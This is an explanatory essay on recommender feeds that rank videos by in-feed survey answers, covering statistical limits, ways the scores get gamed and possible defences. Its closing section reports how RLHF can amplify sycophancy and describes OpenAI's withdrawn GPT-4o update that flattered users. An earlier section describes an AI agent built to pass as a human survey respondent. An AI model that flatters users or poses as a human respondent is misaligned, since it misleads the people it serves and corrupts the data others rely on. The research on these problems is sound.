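Watch time and satisfaction both rose on Kuaishou, which is unsurprising because people there also engage more with the videos they call satisfying. But the new model had extra networks as well as the survey answers, so some of the gain in watch time may come from the model being bigger than the existing one. Forwards, a form of engagement, rose more than satisfied answers did.

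### What a correlation of 0.2 does to a ranking

Predictions were less useful on one platform, which reported a weak correlation, typically around 0.2, between predicted and actual answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the platform could do better in certain cases.

To see what this means for a single video, suppose that predictions and answers are jointly normal. Both then follow a bell curve, and the average answer rises in a straight line with the prediction. If each is measured in standard deviations from its own average, then

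expected answer = correlation × prediction

A video predicted two standard deviations above average is in the top 2% or so. At a correlation of 0.2, its expected answer is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average. The answers also vary almost as much around that point as they do across all videos, because the predictions account for only 0.2², or 4%, of the variance. The table shows how this changes with a better model:

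| Correlation | Expected answer for a video predicted at +2 | Chance that its answer is below average | Expected answer for the top prediction of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.4 | 34% | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | 12% | +1.3 |
| 0.8 | +1.6 | 0.4% | +2.0 |

The highest of 100 predictions is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the model were perfect, the answer for that video would be equally far above average. The weak model achieves a fifth of that improvement, which is still useful. If the standard deviation is one point on a five-point scale, the weak model's top choice scores half a point more than a video picked at random.

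The correlation also depends on which items are compared. In the MovieLens study of films that members had not yet seen, Chen and colleagues found that the site's predicted ratings correlated at 0.54 with members' later ratings in a broad sample of films, though only 60 of those films had later ratings. Among films drawn from the hundred that the site ranked highest for each member, the correlation was 0.21. The films in this second group all had similar predicted ratings, so differences in those predictions could explain less of the variation in members' ratings. The same problem arises in a feed's final stage, because earlier stages have removed most of the videos that are easy to reject.

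A standard recommender that the researchers trained themselves did better, reaching 0.52 on the same top-hundred films, so the low figure was partly due to the site's own algorithm.

### Why the top of the list is overestimated

Ranking also favours videos whose predictions happen to be too high, even when the model is right on average. Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) call this maximization bias in *Calibration Matters*. They studied online advertising, where a system picks the advertisements with the highest predicted click rates. On real data, they found errors consistently above 3% when they did not correct for the bias.

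The problem gets worse when the candidates differ from the examples the model learned from. An advertising model learns from advertisements that won earlier auctions but has to choose among many that never did. Survey models have a similar problem, because people can only rate videos the feed has shown them.

For example, suppose 100 videos each have a true 50% chance of satisfying a viewer. Half are of a familiar kind, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for these and 15 points for the unfamiliar half. The highest estimate will be about 61% on average among the familiar videos and about 84% among the unfamiliar ones, so the top of the list will consist largely of unfamiliar videos. Engineers often design models to keep uncertain predictions close to the average, which reduces this effect.

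Films that MovieLens predicted its members would rate five stars later got an average of 3.8, lower than the 4.0 for films it predicted at four and a half. When members themselves expected to give a film five stars, they later gave it 4.5 on average.

Fan and colleagues correct for maximization bias by pulling all the predictions towards their average by the same proportion. This doesn't change the order of the predictions, but the correction matters in advertising, where the predictions determine how much to bid. In a feed that adds a survey score to engagement scores, the correction has the same effect as lowering the survey weight. A platform that tunes its weights through experiments may already be making this correction without knowing it. But applying the same correction to every prediction can't help when the errors are larger for some kinds of video than for others.

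Another option is to act only on confident predictions. Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta built a model to predict whether people would say they were likely to come back to the platform for similar posts. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, where 80% of the positive predictions were correct. It loses points if the chance is below 0.38, where 60% of the negative predictions were correct, and the loss grows as the chance falls. Videos in between keep their original score.

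Even with these limits, viewers would have rated about four in ten of the demoted videos favourably. The true figures for a whole audience may differ, because the engineers left neutral answers out of the training data.

### Is a predicted answer just engagement renamed?

Bakhshi and colleagues argue that survey answers provide information that engagement doesn't. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and found less than 0.15 between the survey answers and any single engagement signal. A value of 0.15 is further from independence than it may sound. If the unit is the nat, which is common in statistical software, 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two normally distributed quantities.

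More importantly, that result is about the answers people gave, while the feed uses predicted answers. A prediction can't contain information about a particular video that the model's inputs lack. Those inputs include predicted engagement, past engagement rates and negative feedback, along with facts about the content. If the answers had almost nothing in common with engagement, a model that relied on engagement would predict them badly.

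A simple example shows what the objection gets right. Suppose a platform scores videos by adding the predicted chance that someone will finish a video to the chance that they will share it. It then surveys viewers and learns that finishing a video is a good sign and sharing it is a bad one:

predicted answer = 0.4 + 0.8 × finish − 0.6 × share

| Video | Finish | Share | Engagement score | Predicted answer | Total |
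|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage clip | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.44 | 1.54 |
| Repair guide | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.64 |

The outrage clip ranks higher on engagement alone, but the repair guide ranks higher once the platform adds the predicted answer. The new total equals 0.4 + 1.8 × finish + 0.4 × share. Because the predicted answer is calculated entirely from engagement, the platform could have produced the same order without a survey term by giving more weight to finishing and less to sharing.

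But the order did change, and without the survey the platform would have had no reason to choose those weights. Asking people therefore makes a difference, even though the objection is correct about where the information on each video comes from.

Survey answers can also show that the same action means different things in different situations. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied searches in which an AI-written summary appeared above the ordinary results. Search engines usually treat more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign of satisfaction. But a long visit to a result below an AI summary may mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it made the person curious to read more, so no single weight on long visits is right in both cases. The researchers trained a language model on people's satisfaction ratings and had it interpret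 each action in context, and it predicted satisfaction better than earlier methods. The model also read the query, the summary and the pages people visited, so the improvement came from more information as well as better weights.

A model whose only inputs are predicted actions has to give the same survey score to any two videos with the same predictions, even if viewers would later be glad they watched one and regret watching the other. Adding features that describe the content can help, for instance if viewers of a certain kind of video tend to be less satisfied than their engagement suggests.

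### Which results can tell the difference

Engagement and satisfaction both rose in the main results from Meta and Kuaishou, so those results can't show how much the survey answers contributed. Both could rise because the platform had built a better engagement model, or because satisfied people watch more.

A cleaner test would keep the model the same and change only the answers it learns from. Li and colleagues came close by adding survey answers to the training of EMER, a ranking model that Kuaishou had trained on behaviour. The new version's video rankings matched people's survey answers more closely. This is good evidence that the model learned something from the answers that it had not learned from behaviour, although the comparison was offline and did not measure anyone's experience of the resulting feed.

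Outcomes that the model was not trained to predict also give evidence of what it learned. When TikTok launched its survey model, reports from users fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, according to Yu and colleagues, while the share of survey answers calling videos inappropriate fell by 2.06%. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Cunningham and colleagues report that test and also cite leaked Facebook analyses in which highly engaging political posts tended to be of low quality. If the predicted answers had duplicated the engagement score, adding them to the ranking should not have reduced misinformation.

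These results are evidence against the strong form of the objection, that only the name changes. They are consistent with a weaker form, that the benefit comes from weighting engagement data better. Some platforms have achieved similar benefits without new survey answers. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts and other negative feedback to predict which posts people would dislike. Using these predictions in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

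*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from Kuaishou. Different user actions often favor different videos in a pair, as when one video gets more clicks and the other gets more watch time. Ordinary training gives these pairs the same weight as pairs in which every action favors the same video. The researchers had their model estimate its own uncertainty about each video and gave more weight to the uncertain pairs. When they added this method to EASQ, without collecting more survey answers, the share of lists with a satisfying video in first place rose from 48% to 53% on a test that used survey answers as the standard.

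That gain is larger than EASQ's improvement over the best earlier method, which was about 1 percentage point in one setting and 3 in the other. Much of what a ranking model can learn from surveys may therefore already be present in behavioural data that the model has been using badly. But EASQ had learned from the surveys beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that Kuaishou could do without survey answers. The live test also reported only behaviour and retention.

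Shao and colleagues also found that the model's uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the size of the disagreement between behaviour and survey answers. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, since the average of several conflicting signals can't fully match a definite answer. The correlation still suggests that behaviour is least reliable when the signals conflict, so it would be sensible for a platform to use its limited number of surveys in those cases.

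MovieLens members had said how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict these expected ratings from the site's data on the films and on members' past ratings, and it explained 31% of the variation. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the ratings that members later gave. A model trained directly on the later ratings did about as well, at 0.59, so predicting what people would say offered no advantage over using the same data to predict their ratings.

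The part of the statements that the model could not predict still had a correlation of 0.44 with the later ratings. Members evidently knew things about their own taste that the data did not contain, perhaps because they had seen a trailer or heard about the film from a friend. The researchers could not recover this knowledge from what the same members had said about other films. Adding summaries of those earlier statements reduced the model's squared error by at most 4%, which was indistinguishable from zero, while adding the statement about the film itself reduced it by 26%.

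MovieLens data consist of ratings, which are already a form of stated preference. A model can learn more from survey answers on a video platform that has mostly clicks and watch time. But a survey shown after a video comes too late to help that viewer decide whether to watch it. The platform can use the answer only for what it implies about other videos and other viewers, and in the MovieLens data that information added the least.

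## Ways to raise the score without improving the experience

The errors described so far would arise even if nobody gained from a high score. But when a feed ranks by survey answers, several groups have something to gain. The company wants people to come back, video makers want a higher place in the feed, users want to steer what they see next, and fraudsters may have something to promote. All of them can game the score, which means raising it without improving what it is meant to measure.

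### A question about coming back

The company has the most control because it writes the question. Bakhshi and colleagues, the Meta team that predicts whether people will return for similar posts, compared three questions on a video feed between December 2024 and January 2025. Different users in 18 countries answered each one, always on a five-point scale:

| What the question asked | Answers |
|---|---|
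| How likely the person was to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" | 63,708 |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

Meta calls the question about returning "Retentive Relevance." The team based it on a psychological theory that people's intentions predict their behavior well. In trial interviews, seven of eight people could reliably tell it apart from the other two questions.

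The team then built a model to predict whether a user would watch more than a minimal number of videos the next day. Its baseline inputs were 28 days of engagement history, the user's activity that day, what they did with the video, and some facts about the video and the user. The team added one survey answer at a time to see whether the predictions improved. The table also gives results for users with little engagement history. AUC again runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect model.

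| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, little history | AUC, little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. For users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, comment or share did.

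Asking people whether they will come back unsurprisingly helps predict whether they do. The other two questions may still be good measures of their own subjects. For example, a viewer can find a video well worth their time but be too busy to watch anything the next day. A question can also help retention without predicting who returns the next day, as the one about interests did on Facebook Reels.

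### Whose interests does the question measure?

When a survey asks viewers how likely they are to return for more videos on a topic, they predict what they will do, but the ranking formula treats their answers as what they want. Someone who watches political arguments every night and wishes they could stop can truthfully answer "very likely", and the feed will then promote political arguments. Someone who has just learned to fix a dripping tap may answer "unlikely" about plumbing videos, even though the one they watched saved them a repair bill.

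Bakhshi and colleagues have a reasonable case that such conflicts are uncommon. When they averaged each user's answers for one kind of content, intention to return correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with matching interests. The correlation with "worth your time" was higher for motivational, educational and do-it-yourself videos, at 0.69, so the plumbing example may be unusual. Still, a correlation of 0.63 means the two measures share only about 40% of their variance, so there could still be many videos that people come back to but don't think worthwhile.

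The team's other evidence is a 14-day live test in which the feed raised or lowered videos according to predicted answers:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | ±0.039 |
| How often people liked a video | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| How often people skipped a video | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
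| Negative feedback | −1.53% | ±0.10 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only percentages make sense for sessions. The gain in retention is therefore three extra sessions for every 10,000, with a margin of error nearly as large. Reported content fell by about 45 times as much as sessions rose, which would be odd if the question served only the company. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that asking about intent aligns the interests of users and the platform, and makes ranking easier to interpret than guessing from behaviour does.

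However, almost any sensible survey might reduce complaints. TikTok's survey model is unrelated to returning, and user reports fell there too. The Meta team ran no live test of its other two questions, so we don't know whether "worth your time" would have reduced complaints more. People report and skip videos that annoy them in the moment, but someone with a habit they regret may never report the videos that feed it.

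Two weeks is also a short time, and the team acknowledges that its results don't establish any longer-run value to users. Longer experiments have sometimes reversed the early result, even on the company's own measures. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which some users had fewer quality adjustments in their feeds. After a month those users were more active, with about 0.4% more post views, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise by three months.

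The return question therefore measures something the company wants, which overlaps a good deal with what users want. Where the two differ, ranking by the answers favours the company.

### Choosing a question for the answers it gets

A company can also pick a question because the answers support a decision it has already made. Tom Cunningham, the first author of the workshop summary, writes in his essay *Ranking by engagement* (2023) that platforms try several wordings, compare the answers with internal measures of quality and offensiveness, and keep the wording whose answers match those measures best. He thinks this is why some questions are so awkward, such as "is this good for the world?"

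The essay's explanation is that platforms want less hateful, sexual or misleading content but don't want to appear to judge it. Appealing to users' preferences looks more neutral. According to Cunningham, Facebook's feed engineers were told in 2020 to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to talk only about what users prefer.

The workshop summary says more bluntly that a platform can look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. It adds that former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. It cites Cunningham's essay for this, so the two documents count as one source. But an internal Facebook document from 2020 is consistent with the claim, since it describes the question as a way to support models that demote unwanted content.

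This practice can be innocent. Survey researchers routinely check a new question against another measure of the same thing. According to the essay, people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", so a platform that wants to find misinformation has good reason to look for a question that identifies it better.

If a company chooses a survey wording because the answers agree with its internal measure, it can't present that agreement as independent evidence that users endorse the measure, because the selection produced it. Some of the agreement may also be luck. If a company tries 20 wordings that have no real connection with misinformation, and tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to have a connection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing the chosen question on new posts would guard against such chance results, and publishing the rejected wordings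 would let outsiders see how many the company tried.

### What students reward

Companies have published little about how video makers respond to survey-based ranking. Universities have much more experience of rewarding people for survey scores, because many use students' ratings to decide which teachers to hire, promote and keep.

Students usually choose their own courses, which makes it hard to tell whether highly rated teachers are better. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. Everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam. In introductory calculus, each professor marks the same question for every student, so a generous marker can't favour their own class. Students must then take more advanced courses in mathematics,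 science and engineering, regardless of how they did in calculus. This let the researchers measure each calculus professor's effect on students' results in both the calculus exam and later courses.

Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in calculus but lower ratings to those whose classes did well in later courses. This held for all six rating questions in the paper, including the one about how much students had learned. Professors' rankings by student rating had a correlation of 0.36 with their rankings by calculus results and −0.31 with their rankings by results in later courses. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for ratings.

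All the professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught the exam questions at the expense of deeper understanding. Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus and worse in later courses, which fits this explanation. But Carrell and West also suggest that students who got disappointing grades may have worked harder afterwards. In that case, the later results would partly reflect the students' reaction to a bad teacher.

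The negative relationship is also less certain than it may sound. Carrell and West's direct estimate of the link between a professor's effect on calculus and on later courses was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the abstract of a 2008 version covering more subjects, they called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, which is a weaker claim than saying that higher ratings predict lower achievement.

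*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) found a similar result at a more ordinary university, Bocconi in Milan, which had randomly assigned its 1998 entrants to classes. A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective raised students' later grades by about 1%, but was rated about half a standard deviation lower for overall quality, enough to move someone from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam got higher ratings.

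Braga and colleagues argue that students rate how the course felt to them, and effective teachers make them work harder. Two other findings support this. Students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the form covered the whole course. Classes with more high-ability students, who presumably found the work less painful, gave ratings closer to the teachers' real effectiveness.

The two studies suggest that a teacher could get higher ratings by demanding less of students. Similarly, a video maker could get higher ratings by replacing a difficult explanation with a pleasant one that leaves viewers feeling they have learned something. Neither study shows that teachers deliberately tried to raise their ratings, and at Bocconi it would have been hard to do so by giving high marks, because students filled in the forms before the exam.

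### Studies that disagree

Warnick, Light and Yim (2025), in *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education*, estimated instructors' effects at 33 public universities in Texas and compared them with student ratings at one, Texas Tech. Higher ratings were associated with slightly better grades the following semester, but not with students' earnings six years after they started college. Ratings correlated nearly twice as strongly with how generously the instructor marked as with later grades.

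The Texas universities did not assign students at random, so the researchers compared students who had previously taken similar courses. They checked this method at Purdue University, which for a time had assigned students to courses partly at random. The method ranked instructors in much the same order as the random assignment did. The students in the study are much more typical than those at a military academy, and the study is good evidence that worse teachers don't generally get higher ratings. But the ratings correlate only weakly with grades and not at all with earnings, so they are a poor basis for deciding who keeps a job.

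*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) may explain some of the disagreement. It studied the US Naval Academy, which also assigns students at random, using overall and difficulty ratings from the website RateMyProfessors. Students assigned to instructors with higher overall ratings had worse later results. But when instructors of similar difficulty were compared, students of those with higher overall ratings had better later results. The overall rating apparently reflects both good teaching and low demands, and the difficulty rating helps to separate them. RateMyProfessors relies on volunteers, who may have unusually strong opinions, but the finding suggests that platforms could improve their surveys with one more question, asking how much effort a video took as well as whether it was worth the time.

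Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, concluded that students' ratings of teaching are unrelated to how much they learn. They attributed the positive correlations in earlier reviews to small studies and publication bias, and found little or no correlation in large studies, as Campus Morning Mail reported in *It's the learning not the liking that matters*.

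The pressure to game ratings is probably greatest for teachers on temporary contracts. At Texas Tech, Warnick and colleagues found that these teachers' chances of keeping their jobs dropped abruptly if their ratings were in the bottom 5%. Inside Higher Ed notes that they may feel they have to give higher grades to stay employed.

Scores given by judges other than students can also rise without any visible benefit. Ainsworth and de Barros (2026), in *Evaluation Scores and Student Learning under Compulsory Teacher Re-Evaluation*, found that teachers who completed a compulsory re-evaluation raised their scores by about one standard deviation. They could rule out an effect on student achievement larger than 0.04 standard deviations, and students reported no meaningful change in how the teachers taught. Some of the rise may have been luck, since people who do badly on one test tend to do better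 on the next even if nothing has changed.

### Why everyone ends up with five stars

A score can also go up because the people giving it lower their standards. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Some of this may have come from sellers improving or bad ones leaving, but *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the research, attributes at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards.

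The researchers' explanation is that future customers judge a rating by comparing it with everyone else's, and raters dislike giving a bad rating because it harms the seller. Suppose the average is 4.5 stars and a customer thinks the work deserved a 4. A 4 would look bad next to that average, so the customer gives a 5. When enough people do this, the average rises to 4.8, and even a 4.5 begins to look bad. The process stops only when nearly everyone has the top score, and by then customers can learn very little from the ratings.

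The marketplace then introduced a second feedback system. Raters were candid while the new feedback was private. Once the company made the scores public and they could hurt someone, the same people began inflating them on the same form.

In-feed surveys resemble the private system because the viewer usually has no relationship with the video maker, and the maker doesn't see the answer. A platform could lose this advantage by publishing satisfaction scores or letting makers know that their income depends on the scores. YouTubers already ask viewers to like and subscribe, and could easily ask them to choose five stars if a survey appears.

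### What a viewer can't judge in time

Viewers can also sincerely give a high rating to a video that makes a false claim. They know at once whether a joke is funny, but often can't tell whether a health claim is true. Cunningham's *Ranking by engagement* gives a simple model of the consequences and applies it to clicks on headlines.

Honest publishers choose their most intriguing headlines from among the true ones, while dishonest publishers can use any headline they like. Let s be how rewarding a headline would be if it were true, and suppose a false one is worth nothing to the reader. Readers gradually learn to distrust headlines that sound too good. Dishonest publishers keep adding false headlines wherever clicks are easiest to get, until every headline above some level κ is equally attractive to click. At that point

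share of headlines that are true = κ ÷ s

A headline at twice the level κ is then false half the time, and one at four times κ is false three-quarters of the time. Readers still click on both equally often, because the expected reward from a headline at level s is s × (κ ÷ s) = κ. Readers are reasonable to be sceptical, but the most intriguing headlines are still the least reliable.

A survey would improve on clicks if people knew whether the video was accurate when they answered. A question shown right after the video usually comes too early for them to know. Asking a week later might help with a recipe or a repair, which people can try themselves, but few viewers would ever find out whether a claim about a distant war was true.

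Makers can also target the model that predicts survey answers instead of trying to satisfy viewers. Most videos get their survey scores from these predictions, which rely heavily on predicted engagement and features of the content. Someone who copies a successful video will copy many of those features. Copying has already worked against engagement ranking. Leaked analyses from 2019 found that troll farms, which mainly reposted material that had already done well, ran many of Facebook's top pages and groups.

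### When honest answers pay

Respondents can have their own reasons to misreport. Suppose five people would honestly rate a video 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, for an average of 3.2. One of the people who would give it a 4 thinks 3.2 is too low and reports a 5 instead. This raises the average to 3.4, closer to what that person thinks it should be. But the median, the middle answer when all five are in order, stays at 3.

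The economist Hervé Moulin explained in 1980 why this is a general property of the median. His argument assumes that each person has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it. Someone whose favourite is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating, because their honest answer is already above it. If they answer below the median, they can only move it further from their favourite. An honest answer is therefore never worse for them than a dishonest one, whatever the others say.

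Moulin also showed that a designer can add fixed, imaginary votes without losing this property. Adding four ratings of 1 to the five real ones makes the middle answer 2, which is the lowest real rating. A platform could use a rule like that to be cautious about recommending a video to children, and parents would still have no reason to exaggerate.

The median has serious drawbacks for ranking. If 55% of viewers give one video a 5 and 95% give another a 5, both have a median of 5. The median also protects only against manipulation by individuals acting alone. If three fake accounts add ratings of 5 to the original five ratings, the average rises from 3.2 to about 3.9, while the median rises from 3 to 4. And the rule leads people to report the score they want a video to have, which may not be their opinion of it. A campaigner who wants a video to get the lowest possible score will report a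 1.

Reducing the scale to two values gives some of the same protection. If 4 and 5 both count as "satisfied", changing a 4 to a 5 doesn't raise the score. But someone who would honestly give a 3 can still add a full "satisfied" response by answering 4.

In 2007, the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves examined when people have reason to answer surveys truthfully. They call a survey consequential if respondents think their answers might influence something they care about. If a survey isn't consequential, economic theory gives no reason to expect any particular answer, true or false. In a consequential survey, a single vote between two options encourages honesty as long as more votes for an option make it more likely to be chosen. With three or more options, respondents can do better by voting for their second choice when their favourite has no real chance.

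An argument about surveys for new products applies closely to feeds. Someone asked whether they would buy a product that doesn't exist yet should say yes if they might conceivably want it, because a "yes" makes the company more likely to offer it and they can decide later whether to buy. "Would you like to see more lectures?" has the same flaw, because a user who says yes can skip each unwanted lecture with one swipe. A platform can reduce the problem by asking about a trade-off, such as whether the user wants more lectures and fewer comedies.

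### Answering to train your own feed

People have little reason to lie in a survey of a million people, because one person's answer has almost no effect. They have more reason to lie when their answers personalize their own ranking, because a few answers may noticeably change what they see next. Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry model this as a repeated game between a user and a platform, in which users learn how the algorithm reacts and adjust their behaviour.

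Someone might enjoy every prank clip but want only one video in ten to be a prank. If they notice that two favourable answers fill the feed with pranks, they might usually answer that a prank was not worth their time. The feed would end up about right, but the platform's records would wrongly show that they dislike pranks.

Cen and colleagues find that such behaviour can help the platform in the short term, since users partly correct the algorithm themselves. But because users tailored their answers to one algorithm, the data will be misleading if the company later changes how strongly the feed reacts or uses the old answers to decide which creators to pay. The researchers argue that a platform gets better data when users can trust it not to overreact.

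In a later experiment with a music player, Cen and other colleagues told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. People in the first group used the like and dislike buttons nearly twice as often. About half of participants also reported behaving strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of them.

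Users may answer in-feed surveys less strategically than they press buttons, because the surveys appear rarely and many users don't know that their answers affect ranking. That protection would weaken if platforms became more open about their methods. A better protection is to ask users about the decision the platform is going to make. A prank fan who enjoyed a clip but has seen enough pranks today could then say so, without falsely calling the clip a waste of time.

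People also try to influence what others see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported posts and accounts to help themselves or a cause. Such campaigns are harder to run through surveys, since people can't choose to receive a survey.

### Programs that answer surveys

Fake respondents used to be fairly easy to catch, because simple programs gave random or contradictory answers. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that they can now be hard to detect. He built an AI agent that answered online surveys as an invented person. It passed nearly all the usual attention checks, kept its answers consistent, and could pretend not to know things that an ordinary person wouldn't know. Each completed survey cost very little, and in a close election poll a few dozen fake answers could have changed which candidate was ahead.

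This demonstration showed what one program could do. It didn't measure how many answers in real surveys are fake. Westwood was also concerned with surveys that recruit people online, often for money. To answer an in-feed survey, a program needs an account and has to watch videos until a question appears.

Low response rates undo much of the protection that comes from surveying only a small share of views. Suppose a platform shows a question on 0.5% of views and 2% of people answer, roughly as on Kuaishou. A video with 100,000 genuine views then gets 500 questionnaires and 10 answers. If programs add 1,000 views, they receive about 5 questionnaires and can answer all of them favorably. The programs then supply a third of the answers with only about 1% of the views. If half the genuine answers are favorable, the video's score rises from 50% to 67%.

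### Which defences work

The same arithmetic limits the benefit of random sampling, which Cunningham and colleagues see as an advantage of surveys over engagement and user controls. A platform can choose at random whom to ask, but people who want to influence the score, or programs they run, are much more likely to answer. A thousand devoted fans who each watch a video once would have the same effect as the thousand fake views.

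Inverse propensity weighting helps here, although platforms adopted it for another reason. A viewer with a 2% chance of answering gets a weight of 50, while an account that always answers gets a weight of 1. The score in the example then falls back to (5 × 50 + 5 × 1) ÷ (10 × 50 + 5 × 1), or about 50%. This works only if the platform has enough history to recognize accounts that answer unusually often. Programs could avoid detection by ignoring 98% of questionnaires, as other viewers do, but they would then need 50,000 fake views to submit five answers, and fake traffic on that scale is easier to notice.

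Some platforms also cap how much any one user's reports and blocks count, or give users trust scores that help decide whether a report should demote a post at once or go to a human reviewer. Platforms could apply both methods to survey answers. Caps don't help against someone with thousands of accounts, though trust scores can. But if the platform bases those scores on how often a user agrees with the majority, it will end up ignoring honest people with unusual tastes.

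Survey designers sometimes include hidden questions, which people can't see but a program reading the page's code can. Any answer to one evidently came from a program. This catches crude programs with little effort, but it doesn't catch an AI agent that looks at the screen as a person would, or people paid to tap "yes" all day.

Changing the question people see can also make gaming harder. Carrell and West point to a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to use new exam questions each time, so that teachers gain nothing by coaching students on old ones. A platform could similarly rotate several wordings of its satisfaction question, but it would have to divide an already small number of answers among them.

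None of these methods would catch a company that chose a self-serving question or a video maker who earned sincere praise for a false claim. To catch either, someone has to check the score against an outcome that nobody is rewarded for raising, as the teaching studies did with later grades.

A platform could check whether a higher score reflects a better experience by asking a small random sample of viewers a week later whether they are still glad they watched a video. Suppose that at first half of viewers say right after watching that the video was worth their time. A week later, 80% of them are still glad they watched, compared with 40% of those who said no, so 60% are glad overall. After a year, video makers have learned how to get a yes, and the share saying yes has risen to 60%. If both answers still predicted later satisfaction as well as before, the share glad a week later would have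 risen to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%. If it is still 60%, the higher score has brought no lasting benefit.

The delayed question would stay useful only as long as the platform didn't use it in the ranking formula or to set bonuses. It would also miss people who had stopped using the platform. And a company that runs its own audit can choose the outcome it measures as well as the survey question, so it could design a question to predict next-day return and then test that question against next-day return.

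## AI assistants trained on users' approval

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes the answers that people rate, whereas a recommender can only choose among existing videos. The assistant can fit every sentence to the reader, whose message often reveals what they believe and hope to hear. When someone asks for advice, the answer can also change their mind before they rate it.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether they were wrong to skip a friend's wedding. The assistant can earn a thumbs-up with good advice, but also with flattery or a false claim that the person can't check. It can also persuade them that they did nothing wrong, which makes an answer that takes their side look accurate. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

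### How a rating becomes a reward

Developers measure approval in two main ways. Users can rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which costs the developer nothing, but only some users bother to do it. In a pairwise choice, a person picks the better of two answers to the same request. Developers often pay people, called annotators, to make these choices.

Nobody can rate every answer, so developers usually train a reward model, which does the same job as a feed's survey prediction model. For pairwise choices, the standard formula is

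chance that people pick A over B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

where σ, as in Kuaishou's training formula, gives a number between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give 50%. If people pick flattering answers over equally good plain ones 55% of the time, flattering answers get a reward 0.2 higher. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

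*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealized version of this process, with unlimited ratings and training that runs to completion. In that case the chance of an answer after training is proportional to

chance before training × e^(reward ÷ β)

where a smaller β lets the assistant move further from its original behaviour. Suppose 20% of its answers were flattering to begin with, and raters favour flattery by the same 55% to 45%:

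| β | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

A slight preference for flattery in the ratings can therefore produce an assistant that flatters most of the time. The paper attributes the problem to people's preferences rather than to a faulty reward model, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would measure the bias more precisely without removing it. Real training is less exact than the formula, and real answers differ in many ways besides flattery.

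### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

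OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account describes a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy it caused.

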